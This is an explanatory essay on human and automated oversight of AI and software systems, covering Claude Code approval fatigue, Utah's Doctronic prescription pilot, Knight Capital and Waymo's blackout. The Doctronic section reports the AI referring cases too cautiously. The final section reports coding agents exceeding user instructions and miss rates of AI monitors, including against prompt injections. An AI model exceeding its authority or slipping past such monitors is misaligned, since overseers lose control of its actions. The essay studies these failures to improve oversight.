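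Millions of ordinary users now review the actions of AI agents. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, so they evidently can say no, at least when the question is about what they want and comes up only occasionally.

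An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced one of the permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

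Testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the automated check had let through, so adding human review to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%. These figures measure *h* but not *f*, because they don't include how often the testers or the check blocked harmless commands.

Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of theirs. Developers working on their own projects may be more careful, but they would have to catch several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to catch even half of them.

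### The argument over keeping a person

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all 41 rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He cites London police officers who thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were, and American judges who overruled recommendations to release defendants, often to the disadvantage of Black defendants.

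Green's second objection is that the reviewer makes a bad system seem acceptable. An agency can buy an unreliable algorithm, promise that staff will check its output, and blame the staff when it goes wrong. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing" in a paper of that name.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and win public approval before it starts. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. The later experiments support the need for evidence, since the same kind of reviewer can help with one task and do harm in another. They don't show that reviewers are useless, and Green mentions a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

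Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" because hours of approving an agent's actions wear down the attention and skill that oversight requires. This may also harm the system, because developers often train AI on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the next version may learn to sound more confident.

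They think better design can counter this. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the system's, and be asked to approve fewer but more important decisions. Managers could rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure nobody reviews output they stand to benefit from. Managers could also plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch, which would directly estimate *h*. That is otherwise hard to do when real errors are rare. To estimate *f*, they would also need to include cases known to be correct.

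Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan unfolds. They accept that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike tools that slow them down. They draw on research into each problem for their proposals, but present them as a starting point for experiments. The finding that people catch more errors when they judge first is encouraging, but it concerns single decisions, and an agent's user may face hundreds in a day.

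Some reasons for human review also do not depend on accuracy. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. Green accepts that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context, and he cites research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising. Before deciding whether to take a child into care, officials may owe the family a hearing with someone who can understand their situation, even if a statistical model would make fewer mistakes.

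Accountability is a weaker reason to have a person approve every output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job well. In the study's workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. It would be unfair to hold reviewers responsible for errors they had 15 seconds to find. The manager who chooses the system and sets the workload has more control over the result and is a better person to hold accountable.

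Dignity is a stronger reason for human review, but only if the reviewer listens to the case and can change the outcome. A reviewer with hundreds of files to approve usually can't do this. An organisation may reasonably choose this kind of review even if it lowers accuracy. If accuracy fell from 98% to 97%, as in the earlier example, about ten more people in every 1,000 would receive a wrong decision, and they might have preferred to have the machine decide alone.

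## Testing and limits before the human steps back

A tired or hurried reviewer is a weak safeguard, so a lot depends on what an organisation does before it lets a system's decisions take effect without human review. It can restrict the system to a narrow task and exclude cases where a mistake would do the most harm. It can set referral rules that send certain cases to a person, and hard stops that block an action regardless of the system's confidence level. It can also release the system in stages, with people checking every decision at first and fewer as evidence accumulates.

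Hard stops are more dependable than rules that rely on the AI's judgment, provided ordinary software enforces them. Suppose a prescribing system must refer any patient whose case seems complicated. The AI has to judge which cases are complicated, so the error that makes it misjudge a patient may also make it skip the referral. Ordinary software can enforce a rule against treating anyone under 18 using only a verified date of birth, regardless of how the AI assesses the case.

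Utah's trial of Doctronic, a commercial AI service that renews prescriptions, combines these measures. State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials set aside state rules for one company for a limited time. The state and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025, although its title still includes the word "draft" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). Doctronic started renewing prescriptions that December, The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports.

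### How Doctronic handles a request

Doctronic may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed professional wrote the original. It may not start a treatment or change a dose. This rules out some errors, such as choosing the wrong drug for a new illness, but the AI can still renew a medicine that the patient should have stopped.

Under the agreement, the patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the names match and reads the medicine and dose from the picture. It then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and pharmacy records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

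Next, the AI asks why the patient takes the medicine and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. It refers the request if the information conflicts, the answers suggest a complication, or the case is more complex than the agreed limits allow. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to one. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or remotely.

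Many of these rules depend on what the patient reports. In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (2026), Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues object that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They write that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). A patient whose kidneys have begun to fail may feel well, answer every question truthfully and still get a renewal that a blood test would have prevented.

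An outside team also tested the system by deliberately attacking it, a method called red teaming, and found potential weaknesses. The state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, concludes that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. It adds that hard stops prevent anyone from using the service to obtain controlled substances, the legal category for drugs that can be abused.

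### The permitted medicines

The signed agreement lists 192 medicines. Most are for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, but the list also includes contraceptives, melatonin and vitamin E. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and drugs for ADHD, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*.

The state policy office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that the list also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and Nonalgorithmic points out that both need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself proposes that patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first renewal.

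The office proposed more conditions for three drugs that prevent blood clots, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. The AI would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, newly started painkillers and planned operations, and would pass any "yes" answer to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. These conditions are more precise than removing a drug from the list, because whether it is dangerous to stop or to continue a clot-preventing drug may depend on the patient.

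The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, came off the list. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them, and butalbital is a sedative in some headache medicines.

Other Utah pilots exclude certain patients as well as certain drugs. Legion Health's system, which also renews prescriptions, must hand the case to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

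### The three phases

The signed agreement reduces human review in two steps.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review | If no physician acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | The renewal does not go out |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The renewal goes out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The renewal goes out |

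Physicians check the same share of decisions in phases one and two, but in phase two they check them only after the system has issued the renewals. On the ten-level scale of automation, the system would go from level 5 to level 7, skipping level 6, which gives a human time to veto a decision before it takes effect. A physician who finds a bad renewal in phase two can phone the patient, but the patient may already have started taking the tablets.

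Published accounts differ on how to count the 250. The signed agreement counts patients overall. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported early on that physicians were checking the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which the contract did not require at the time. The state has since changed the terms. According to the FAQ, Doctronic must now reach 250 filled prescriptions within a group of medicines and get the office's approval before that group can move to phase two.

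The pilot appears to be in phase one as of December 2026. In October, a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The agreement's 12-month term also ended in October, and the FAQ describes any continuation as a decision for the office. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients, which suggests that the state extended it.

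About three months into the pilot, the status page confirmed that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Early news reports gave a very different impression. Becker's Hospital Review wrote that the AI would renew prescriptions "without physician involvement", and Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* wrote "without human oversight". The state had encouraged this reading with a press release, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), which announced "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". Doctronic's page still advertises its authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". These statements describe what the agreement would permit after phase one.

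The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure its performance, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. According to the FAQ, a company can advance only after meeting its benchmarks, so without a number, the office largely decides whether Doctronic has met them. Legion Health's stricter agreement requires a physician-AI agreement rate above 98% over the first 250 requests and above 99% over the next 1,000.

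### The first results

The state has published five months of results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and considered the other 31% too cautious. For every 1,000 cases, physicians therefore agreed with about 655 renewals and wanted more information on 65, while they agreed with about 193 referrals and considered 87 too cautious.

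| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI referred the case | 193 | 87 |

The 65 renewals matter most for safety because, without a physician, they would have gone straight to a pharmacy. The 87 unnecessary referrals take up physicians' time and make patients wait. In its data sheet, reported by TechTarget, the office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That is fair, but these figures show that the AI can be too cautious with some patients and not cautious enough with others.

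The physicians might have renewed many of the 65 prescriptions once a test result arrived, so wanting more information does not necessarily mean they had found a mistake. Early in the pilot, Doctronic analysed the cases where its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate".

Agreement rates for Doctronic vary widely because they measure different things. The 99.2% in the company's application is how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's main diagnosis matched in only 81%. Neither figure is about renewals. The 91% covers only cases in which the AI recommended a renewal. When referrals are included, physicians agreed with the AI in 84.8% of cases.

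Nonalgorithmic reports that the company has also claimed 97% agreement with human doctors. The five-month figures give only 93.5%, even if every overcautious referral counts as agreement. The 97% may cover a later period or use a narrower definition of disagreement.

In phase one, Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. Their agreement shows that the AI's conclusion was reasonable given that information, but it cannot reveal a problem that appeared only in records that neither the physicians nor the AI had. If the physicians also saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view, automation bias could have raised the agreement rate further.

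According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, so 91% agreement may be close to the best that any reviewer could achieve. The slides also say that an independent evaluation has begun.

Data covering a longer period, January to September 2026, are less favourable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the public radio station KUER published them in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. The 72% in the earlier results probably covers only requests that reached a recommendation, while the 2,317 may include requests from people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that was not on the list.

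Two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they examined. If those 13 were among the completed requests, the rate was at least 2%, and higher if the physicians examined only some of those requests. Ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are now helping the state check the company's figures. The company reports no adverse events, and the physicians' objections don't mean that a patient was injured. But if any of the 13 renewals reached a pharmacy, a physician had approved it first, so the objection counts against that approval as well as the AI.

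### What 250 cases without a serious error can show

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If each renewal has the same probability *p* of a serious error, independently of the others, the chance of finding none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give this result 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

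*p* is 1.19% for 250 renewals and 0.30% for 1,000. A good shortcut, which statisticians call the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

| Renewals with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | about 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But even a phase one with no errors would not rule out a serious error in one of every 84 renewals. That uncertainty can be tolerable while a physician has a chance to stop each bad renewal. Phase two removes that protection while the evidence is still limited, although it would produce more evidence quickly.

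Pass marks that allow some disagreement have the same limitation. Legion Health's system can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests. If it had exactly four, its true disagreement rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3.6%.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate could still be about 2.4% even though they found none in 250. It also assumes that later patients will resemble the first 250. The office acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" in its memorandum, since the people who choose an AI service may be healthier, or more confident with computers, than those who would use it if it became routine.

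Counting cases by drug group makes a large difference. If 2% of requests are for drugs that prevent blood clots, the first 250 patients would include about five such requests. Finding no serious errors in five cases is compatible with an error rate of 45%, so the original rule could have released those drugs on almost no evidence about them. The new rule requires 250 cases for that group alone. Even that may not be enough to test each drug, because the signed list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, and most of the 250 cases could be for aspirin.

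The new rule also makes phase one slow. If the groups are the nine classes in the signed list, phase one requires at least 2,250 prescriptions, 250 for each class. Fewer than 600 were completed in nine months, so no more than two groups could have reached 250. At that pace the whole list would take nearly three years, and the original term was 12 months. The company told Perrone in the summer that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Unless many more patients used the service, the state would have to approve that move with very little evidence for most kinds of medicine.

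### Is ordinary practice the right comparison?

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot from the news. On 20 April 2026 it called for the pilot's immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep renewing without an assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, has said that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed.

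By 28 April the state had refused to halt the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was in phase one, with a licensed physician reviewing every renewal. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the department also said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, but the department's letter did not include their overall conclusions.

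The reply was a good reason not to stop phase one. But the state's main evidence of safety was that physicians had to approve renewals, so the reply does not address the board's worry about what happens when that approval is no longer required.

The memorandum of 6 May gives a fuller defence, comparing the AI with existing renewal practice rather than an ideal consultation. In many practices, a physician who may never have met the patient works through a queue of requests, giving each limited review. Telehealth companies renew long-term medicines without records from the patient's previous doctors. Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine from their own records, without the prescriber's authorisation. Requiring Doctronic to obtain a full medical record would therefore hold the AI to a higher standard than several existing services.

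It could also shut out people with no regular doctor. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and another that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to not taking medicines as prescribed. The second figure is weaker support than it looks, because people skip medicines for many reasons that faster renewal would not address, including side effects and forgetfulness.

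The memorandum also describes the limits of its own comparison. An emergency physician who lacks records can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember the patient, but a text conversation with an AI offers neither advantage. The memorandum acknowledges that past test results and notes matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician then works out whether the medicine could be the cause.

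The office considered three options. The strictest would have allowed a renewal only after the patient's medical record was retrieved or the patient attended a free video appointment, after which Doctronic would keep its own record. The loosest would have left the pilot unchanged. The office recommended the middle option, in which Doctronic suggests both record retrieval and the video appointment on the patient's first or second visit and notes the reason if the patient declines.

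Comparing the AI with ordinary practice is reasonable, because a patient who cannot use Doctronic may get a hurried signature or no renewal at all. But the state has not measured ordinary practice. It acknowledges in its memorandum that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. It can show that clinicians often lack records, but not how many harmful renewals result. The agreement rates do not measure ordinary practice either, because they compare the AI with physicians who rely on information the AI collected.

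The state could directly test the board's concern about missing records with a fairly simple experiment. One group of physicians would see only what the AI gathered, and another would see the full medical records for the same requests. If the second group refused many more renewals, the concern would be justified. If the two groups mostly agreed, that would be good evidence that the state's list of medicines already excludes the cases in which records matter.

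### Autonomy for one task at a time

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two co-authors, argues that some systems should never be built, even for a staged release. The paper ranks AI agents by how much control people hand over to them. At the lowest level, the AI's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the AI chooses which tools to use and in what order. A fully autonomous agent can write and run new code without limits that people have set in advance.

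Mitchell and her co-authors mainly argue that the more control people give up, the greater the risk to them. A more flexible agent can take more actions that nobody anticipated, and one error can spread through a long series of steps. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported an attack by more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. They favour partly autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

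One reply is that autonomy can be partial. Utah's agreement covers one company, one product and one kind of decision, and Doctronic cannot authorize itself to prescribe something new. Even in phase three, it would not be a fully autonomous agent in Mitchell's sense. The experiments on human review also suggest that less human control does not always mean more risk, because a reviewer can make an accurate system's decisions worse.

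The statistical case for staged release is much stronger for narrow systems than for open-ended ones, because it depends on later cases resembling earlier ones. Testers can check 1,000 renewals because they know what a renewal is and can say whether each one was right. An agent that writes its own code has no fixed list of possible actions, so full autonomy removes the assurance that later cases will resemble earlier ones. Success on 1,000 tasks is then weak evidence about the next one if it involves something the agent has never done.

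Permission for narrow tasks can also expand. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford, who analysed the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that designs like Utah's make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

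Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more health pilots that Utah announced in October 2026. One renews prescriptions, another plans exercises for pelvic floor problems, and the third, from Nolla Health, assesses acne from photographs and prescribes initial treatment. Choosing a treatment is a broader task than continuing one, and Utah approved the acne pilot before Doctronic had shown that its system could work safely without physicians' approval.

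Nolla's limits are tighter in other ways. It may prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, check those for the next 400 weekly after they go out, and then check at least 10% each month. According to the FAQ, two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. Before such a pilot can advance, physicians must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed any hard stops. Nolla also met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

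## Stopping a system while it is running

Careful testing can miss a fault that appears only when a system handles its full volume of decisions, so an organisation also needs a way to stop the system while it is in use. This requires a signal that something is wrong, a person or program to decide whether to act on it, a mechanism to stop the system, and a safe state to fall back to, in which the system can remain without doing further harm.

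For a card-fraud filter, the signal to stop it might be a jump in the share of payments it blocks. An engineer on call decides whether to stop the filter, a setting takes it out of service, and a few fixed rules handle payments until it returns. An alert doesn't help if the only person allowed to change the setting can't be reached.

The damage depends on how long the whole sequence takes:

damage = harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

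Suppose a faulty filter blocks 35 genuine payments a minute at a cost of 10 euros each, or 350 euros a minute. If staff need 60 minutes to notice, 20 to decide and 1 to switch it off, the fault costs 81 × 350 = 28,350 euros. A faster switch could save at most 350 euros, while an alert that cut the time to notice to 5 minutes would save 19,250. This calculation assumes a steady rate of harm, although some faults get worse as they run.

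### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The software was rule-based and did not use machine learning, but it is still a good example of a failure to stop a system in time, because its orders took effect without anyone's approval and far faster than a person could check them.

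The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

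In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg and reused the on-off setting that had once activated it. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the setting activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders that the customers no longer needed. It produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

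Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, before any harm had occurred. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened, so Knight probably spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. Its monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits on them, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for halting the order software and no guidance on when to disconnect it, so technicians tried to find the fault while the software was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too and made the harm grow faster.

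If Knight had disconnected the software after five minutes, it would have lost about $50 million at the average rate. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions at an average of $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have tripped automatically in about one second.

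### Limits and kill functions in trading

US law already required such limits. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. They must have automatic controls that block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also catch orders that are probably mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. Each broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

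Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The firm's review of its controls mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

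The SEC also found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses.

Besides the kill function, the EU requires real-time alerts and checks on each order before it reaches the market. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains technical standards for trading messages, lists two of these checks: price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and maximum order values.

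Exchanges can also stop a firm's trading. EU rules reproduced in Better Regulation require trading venues to limit how many orders each member can send per second, and to be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its unexecuted orders. These controls matter because they still work when the firm's own staff are confused about what is happening, as Knight's were.

A kill function cancels waiting orders but does not reverse completed trades. At Knight, it would have left the firm with the positions it had already taken, and the software would have kept sending new orders unless someone also disconnected it. Limits that apply before an order goes out therefore protect a firm better than a kill function, provided the firm sets them sensibly. A limit that is too tight will halt legitimate trading on a busy day.

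### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In some organisations, a few people support many machines and step in only when a machine alerts them. Driverless taxis are the best-documented example. Their AI is embedded, but standalone systems that refer cases to a small team can run into the same staffing problem.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about 43 cars for each assistant (*Advice, not control*, Waymo, 2026). They do not watch the cars continuously. When a car is unsure, it sends them a question, and its software can use or reject the answer. A car makes most driving decisions unattended, but if it waits for an assistant's confirmation before crossing a junction, the assistant is a human in the loop for that decision.

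Remote assistants for self-driving cars can be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The senator's office also asked seven companies how often their remote staff help cars, and all seven refused to answer.

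On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. At about 5 pm, requests rose sharply and answers slowed, and some cars were stuck at junctions. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that it suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

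SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. Waymo's filing lists 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some of them unrelated to dark traffic lights. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car.

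Waymo's and the city's accounts also differ on when the trouble began. Waymo's filing describes no notable problems at dark traffic lights in the first hours. The city's records, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), show that a Waymo car was in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, and that they had to move it. Emergency dispatchers started calling Waymo's hotline at about 3 pm. They made 31 calls, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo may be right about the traffic lights, but the city's calls were a sign that the company's support was under strain two hours before the surge.

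### Why average workload misleads

Support that is adequate on an ordinary day can still fail. Suppose five assistants support 200 cars, close to Waymo's ratio, and each request takes one minute. The companies do not publish how often their cars need help, so suppose each car needs it about once an hour. The assistants are then busy about two-thirds of the time, and waits are short.

In a blackout, each car sends a request after every 10 minutes of driving. The five assistants can answer only five requests a minute, so each of the 200 cars gets an answer once every 40 minutes on average. It drives for 10 minutes and stands still for the other 30, so about 150 cars are stationary at any moment.

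| Assistants during the blackout | Cars standing still | Time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 20 | about 20 | just over 1 minute |

If the blackout lasts two hours, the assistants' average workload for the day rises only from 67% to 69%, so a manager looking at that figure would see nothing wrong. The daily average is a good guide to staffing needs when requests are independent, but a blackout causes many cars to need help at the same time.

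Doubling the staff still leaves half the cars stationary. It may be cheaper to reduce the number of requests. If the cars received a signal about the blackout and went back to sending one request an hour, the original five assistants could cope. Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces requests about dead traffic lights. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests.

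The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that clearing the street could require moving certain cars first. That is difficult if the support system handles each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo explained that it wanted riders already in its cars to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

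However, Waymo could have stopped accepting new riders while letting current trips finish. An earlier pause would have mattered because clearing the streets took much longer than deciding to suspend the service. The city received most reports of stalled cars between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. In the formula's terms, the time to stop was longer than the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension.

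Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The table suggests that, unless requests fell, a backup team would have to be large or arrive quickly to make much difference.

### Software that approves an agent's actions

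AI programming agents create a similar staffing problem on a single computer, because one user may have to approve hundreds of actions. Approval fatigue makes people unreliable at this, so Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions for the user. The check happens before the action, so correctly blocking a harmful action prevents the damage.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval for anything outside it. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the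 user.

Anthropic checks an agent's actions in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and if it flags an action, a model reasons through the case more carefully. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a dangerous action.

In tests from March 2026, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also increased the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

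| Automatic check | What the company tested it on | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |
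| Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks, after improvements to the check | 7% |

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or file to hijack the agent that reads it. The two companies built different tests, so the table does not show which check is better. Only the top row uses real cases, and there are so few that the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

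BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test of Anthropic's check with a much less favourable result. In 128 constructed scenarios, the check missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. This second-hand account of a small test deserves less weight than the companies' detailed reports, but it is still a reason not to treat any one miss rate as a property of the product.

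Suppose the check examines 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At Anthropic's March rates, it would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions and let about two dangerous ones through. A wrong block usually requires just one retry. A missed action might overwrite a file or destroy a company's database, so counting misses is of little use without also measuring the harm they do.

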